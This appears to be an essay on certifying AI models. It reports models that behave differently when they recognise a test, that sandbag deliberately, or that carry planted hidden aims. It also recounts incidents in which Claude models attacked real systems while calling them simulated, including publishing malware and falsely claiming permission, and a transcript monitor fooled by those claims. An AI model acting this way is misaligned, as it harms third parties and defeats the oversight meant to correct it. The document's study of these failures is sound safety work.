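A model's ability to recognise a test matters for certification only if it changes what the model does. Abdelnabi and Salem examined this in three open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025). They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests, with one request in each pair naming a plausible website and the other an obviously fictitious one. They then trained a simple detector, called a probe, to find the internal signals that accompanied the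 models' remarks about being tested, and adjusted the models to strengthen or weaken those signals.

Strengthening the signals raised the share of QwQ's answers whose reasoning mentioned a test from 17.7 percent to 57.9 percent, while weakening them lowered it to 0.8 percent. Weakening the signals also doubled the rate at which another model, Qwen3, carried out harmful tasks involving realistic data. But strengthening them made models more likely to carry out harmful tasks that were plainly hypothetical, perhaps because nothing seemed to be at stake. A model that recognises a test can therefore appear safer or more dangerous than it is.

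How often a model refuses harmful requests also seems to depend on the kind of test its reasoning describes. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave 55 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B, 500 times each. It refused 35 percent of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 43 percent when its reasoning described a test of its abilities, and 80 percent when its reasoning described a test of its safety. If mentioning a test caused the higher rates, a certifier who counted every answer would report the overall rate of 45 percent and overstate refusals in ordinary use by ten percentage points.

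When a model remarks that it may be being tested and then refuses a request, the remark may not have caused the refusal, since an especially alarming request could prompt both. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore inserted sentences about being tested into reasoning that had none, and let the model continue. Ten of the 11 sentences shifted its behaviour in the direction they had predicted, and their main comparison produced a gap of 22 points. The paper contradicts itself on which sentences raised compliance and which lowered it, so it is better evidence that the wording affects compliance than of the direction of the effect. They also chose the 55 requests that drew the most remarks about testing. Similar experiments on eight open models in 2026 found little change in most of them, and Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety.

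Some evidence also comes from a commercial model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes a common weakness of experiments that adjust a model's internals. The signals for "this is a test" may overlap with those for "refuse this request". Weakening the first could then directly weaken the second, and the model would refuse less even if its belief that it was being tested had no influence on its answer.

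A certifier can't solve the problem by discarding answers that mention a test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to use a harmless programming convention more often in test-like settings, then removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning. Their main model still used the convention 7 percentage points more often in test-like settings, and a smaller model used it 65 points more often.

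### Models that took real systems for a simulation

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a fuller account of the break-ins at outside organisations that it had begun to disclose in July. In each of the four incidents, a Claude model was given a fictional target to attack and told that it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

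In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79 percent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion for only 1 percent of its actions.

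Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that the internet might be real, but its actions hardly changed. It gave up its original route only when told outright in a message that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of the replays.

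Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by claiming permission it didn't have. When Anthropic paused its transcript and asked, it said its target was a real company 89 percent of the time, but it also said it had permission to attack 75 percent of the time. When asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that nobody had. A test of whether the model could tell real systems from simulated ones would have missed this problem.

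Mythos 5 did harm while describing the real world as a test, unlike Volkswagen's cars, which ran cleanly when their software detected a test. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no indication of misbehaviour this severe. Its auditors had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the rules and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Anthropic has since built such a simulation. Over 150 simulated runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. The improvement is encouraging, but the two newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. Opus 5's result would be alarming if the model would do the same to a real company, and mostly harmless if it could reliably tell real companies from simulated ones. A simulation can't show which is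 true, because the model can only be wrong in calling its surroundings fake if they are real.

These tests also exaggerate the danger in some respects. The automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the original incidents happened with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack anything.

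### Searching for something planted

It is harder still to certify that a model has no hidden aim, because the aim may not show in any answer the tester collects. Researchers study this by planting an aim in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues taught a model about some fifty invented flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it went on to exploit others that its training had never rewarded. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, which it could pursue in new ways.

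Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. Three had its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its training data, and all found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. Automated tests usually have no more access than the fourth team had, and the same is true of much of the work at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels.

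The search was probably easier than a real one. The training data contained documents about the invented flaws, which a team could look up once it had a clue. The teams also knew that there was something worrying to find. Auditors of a commercial model don't know that, so if they find nothing, they can't tell whether they missed a problem or there wasn't one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a harder search for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Developers set their risk tiers using claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and sandbagging can make those claims wrong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the question included a password. The other team had to identify which models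 were underperforming and on which tests.

In the first phase, the searchers had 160 hours of staff time and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and accusing all three innocent models, largely because harmless oddities in the models' behaviour looked suspicious. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. The contest shows that a capable team with a month of staff time couldn't reliably tell the models apart. It doesn't show that the methods were worse than guessing, because someone tossing a coin for each model would do at least as badly as the first result about 19 percent of the time.

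Removing the underperformance was much easier than detecting it. Both sandbagging models performed at their full level after training on a single correct answer from the relevant test. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. A certifier who only needs to know what a model can do could use this method without deciding whether the model was sandbagging.

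Taylor and colleagues warn that full performance may be easier to restore in models trained to underperform unless given a password than in models that sandbag spontaneously. Spontaneous sandbagging may be rare so far. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of an AISI report by the law firm CMS, says that models could sandbag when told to but that there was no evidence yet of them doing so spontaneously.

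### The next version

A certificate for a tested model is weak evidence about its successor, partly because the successor may be better at recognising the test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were consistently better at recognising tests across several model families. Bharadwaj summarises work by the AI company Goodfire and AISI, which found that newer open models more often mention that they are being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety. A higher safety score for a new version could therefore reflect better behaviour or better recognition of the test.

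Small changes in training can also matter more than tests reveal, even when testers compare models trained with and without the change. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its task. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs and staff found that version more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

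A certifier can examine how a developer trains and tests its models, much as a CMMI appraiser examines a firm's processes. This examination may justify some optimism about the next version, but someone still has to test that version.

### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's internals helps assess claims about its aims because it provides evidence beyond the model's own statements. The successful teams in the hidden-objective study used internal features as well as behaviour and training data. In the sandbagging contest, probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but also falsely flagged models that were not sandbagging.

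The tools' output is hard to interpret. One tool that Anthropic used on Mythos 5 translates internal activity into paragraphs of English, but the paragraphs can include made-up content. This tool and a second one gave weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

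Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms if hidden aims were rare. If 1 model in 100 had a hidden aim, and a detector was right 95 percent of the time both for models with hidden aims and for models without them, only 16 percent of its alarms would be genuine. A clean result would be more useful, because it would lower the chance of a hidden aim from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent.

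Nobody can yet issue a certificate that states a detector's error rates, because measuring them requires many models whose aims are already known. The AISI study by Taylor and colleagues had ten models across its practice and final games, too few to estimate these rates. Even a large collection of models with planted aims might give the wrong rates, because such models may differ internally from models that acquired an aim by accident.

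### Proofs about small parts

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no sample can. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, do what their specification requires. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, such as how a network responds when another aircraft is far away. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and took a few measurements as input.

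Language models' vast size makes it difficult to prove that they have a given property. A proof also requires someone to state the property as a precise condition, and nobody knows how to do that for "honest" or "has no hidden aims". Faster computers and more efficient proof methods would not remove that second obstacle. A proof about only the model's arithmetic also wouldn't cover the surrounding software.

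The small programs around a model are much better candidates for formal proof than the model itself. A bank could put a program between its assistant and the payment system that rejects any refund above $100 unless an employee has approved it. That rule is precise, the program might be only a few hundred lines long, and a proof that the program enforces the rule would cover any request the model sent. The proof would still assume that the model has no other way to move money.

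### Expert judgement in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of a main claim, smaller claims that support it, evidence for each of those, and answers to the likely objections. For the bank, the main claim might be that the assistant won't cause customers serious losses this quarter. Supporting claims could be that the assistant rarely helps with fraud, that the refund limit works, that staff notice trouble within an hour, and that they can then switch the assistant off.

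Laying out the argument lets a critic challenge a particular step, which is hard to do with a single grade. It also lets experts use evidence that a test can't score, such as how the developer trained the model. Li and colleagues argue that a safety case built on an easily recognised benchmark must allow for the model behaving differently in use. Experts have to judge how large that allowance should be, because no test measures it.

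Even when experts are confident in each claim, the case as a whole can deserve less confidence. If the bank's case needs all four supporting claims, and each is independently 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all four hold is 81 percent. Experts may also assume the conclusion they are supposed to test. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. That assumption turned the safety case into a more expensive form of checkbox compliance.

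A reviewer who is paid to find the weakest step, and whose fee doesn't depend on approval, would provide some protection. The published case should include the reviewer's doubts, so that a buyer can see which claims rest on measurement and which on opinion.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers real requests and consequences, which a test can only imitate. A monitor that runs in time can also stop an action before it does harm. Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of its incidents and found that its new live monitors, built to catch models leaving their test environments, reliably caught this behaviour.

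Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, did less well. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's, because it treated the model's claim that nothing was real as true. A certificate that relies on monitoring therefore needs the monitor's measured error rates on the kind of failure it is supposed to catch.

Finding incidents in past records can also take months. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and the company did not find it until August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as severe. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Certificates that depend on monitoring should therefore expire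 quickly, and whoever issues them should retest the monitor for each new model.

### Limiting what the system may do

A practical engineer might reply that this uncertainty matters little if the system can't do serious damage. A bank doesn't need to know its assistant's goals if the assistant can pay out at most $100 per refund and $5,000 a day. Software can check those limits, and it may be possible to prove that they hold, so a certifier could state the largest possible loss from refunds without claiming anything about the model's character.

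The Claude incidents partly support this reply. Anthropic believes they wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But everyone involved thought the barrier was in place, and the models' instructions stated that it was. So a certifier has to test the barrier by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment, and repeat the test whenever someone changes the configuration.

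Limits also make agents less useful. UK AISI gave agents internet access in one of its cybersecurity tests because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) says the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work. A company whose agents have to browse the web, send emails and change software must choose every day between limiting them and letting them do the work its customers want.

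A loss that is small for one customer can be large overall. If 10,000 businesses used the same model with the same $5,000 limit, a fault that appeared everywhere at once could cost $50 million in a day. Separate tests at each business wouldn't reduce that risk much, because every business would be testing the same model.

The refund limit blocks a large payment whether or not anyone is watching, so Verma (2026) goes too far in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* by objecting that people can't contain what they can't see. The objection is stronger when an agent writes software that other people will later run with wider permissions than the agent had. The agent's own limits no longer apply when the software runs, so someone has to understand what it does.

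Advice is harder to contain than payments, because the person who receives it takes the action. An assistant with no access to accounts can still persuade a customer to choose the wrong mortgage. A bank could certify that the assistant never moves more than $5,000 a day, but to assess its mortgage advice, the bank would need qualified staff to read a sample.
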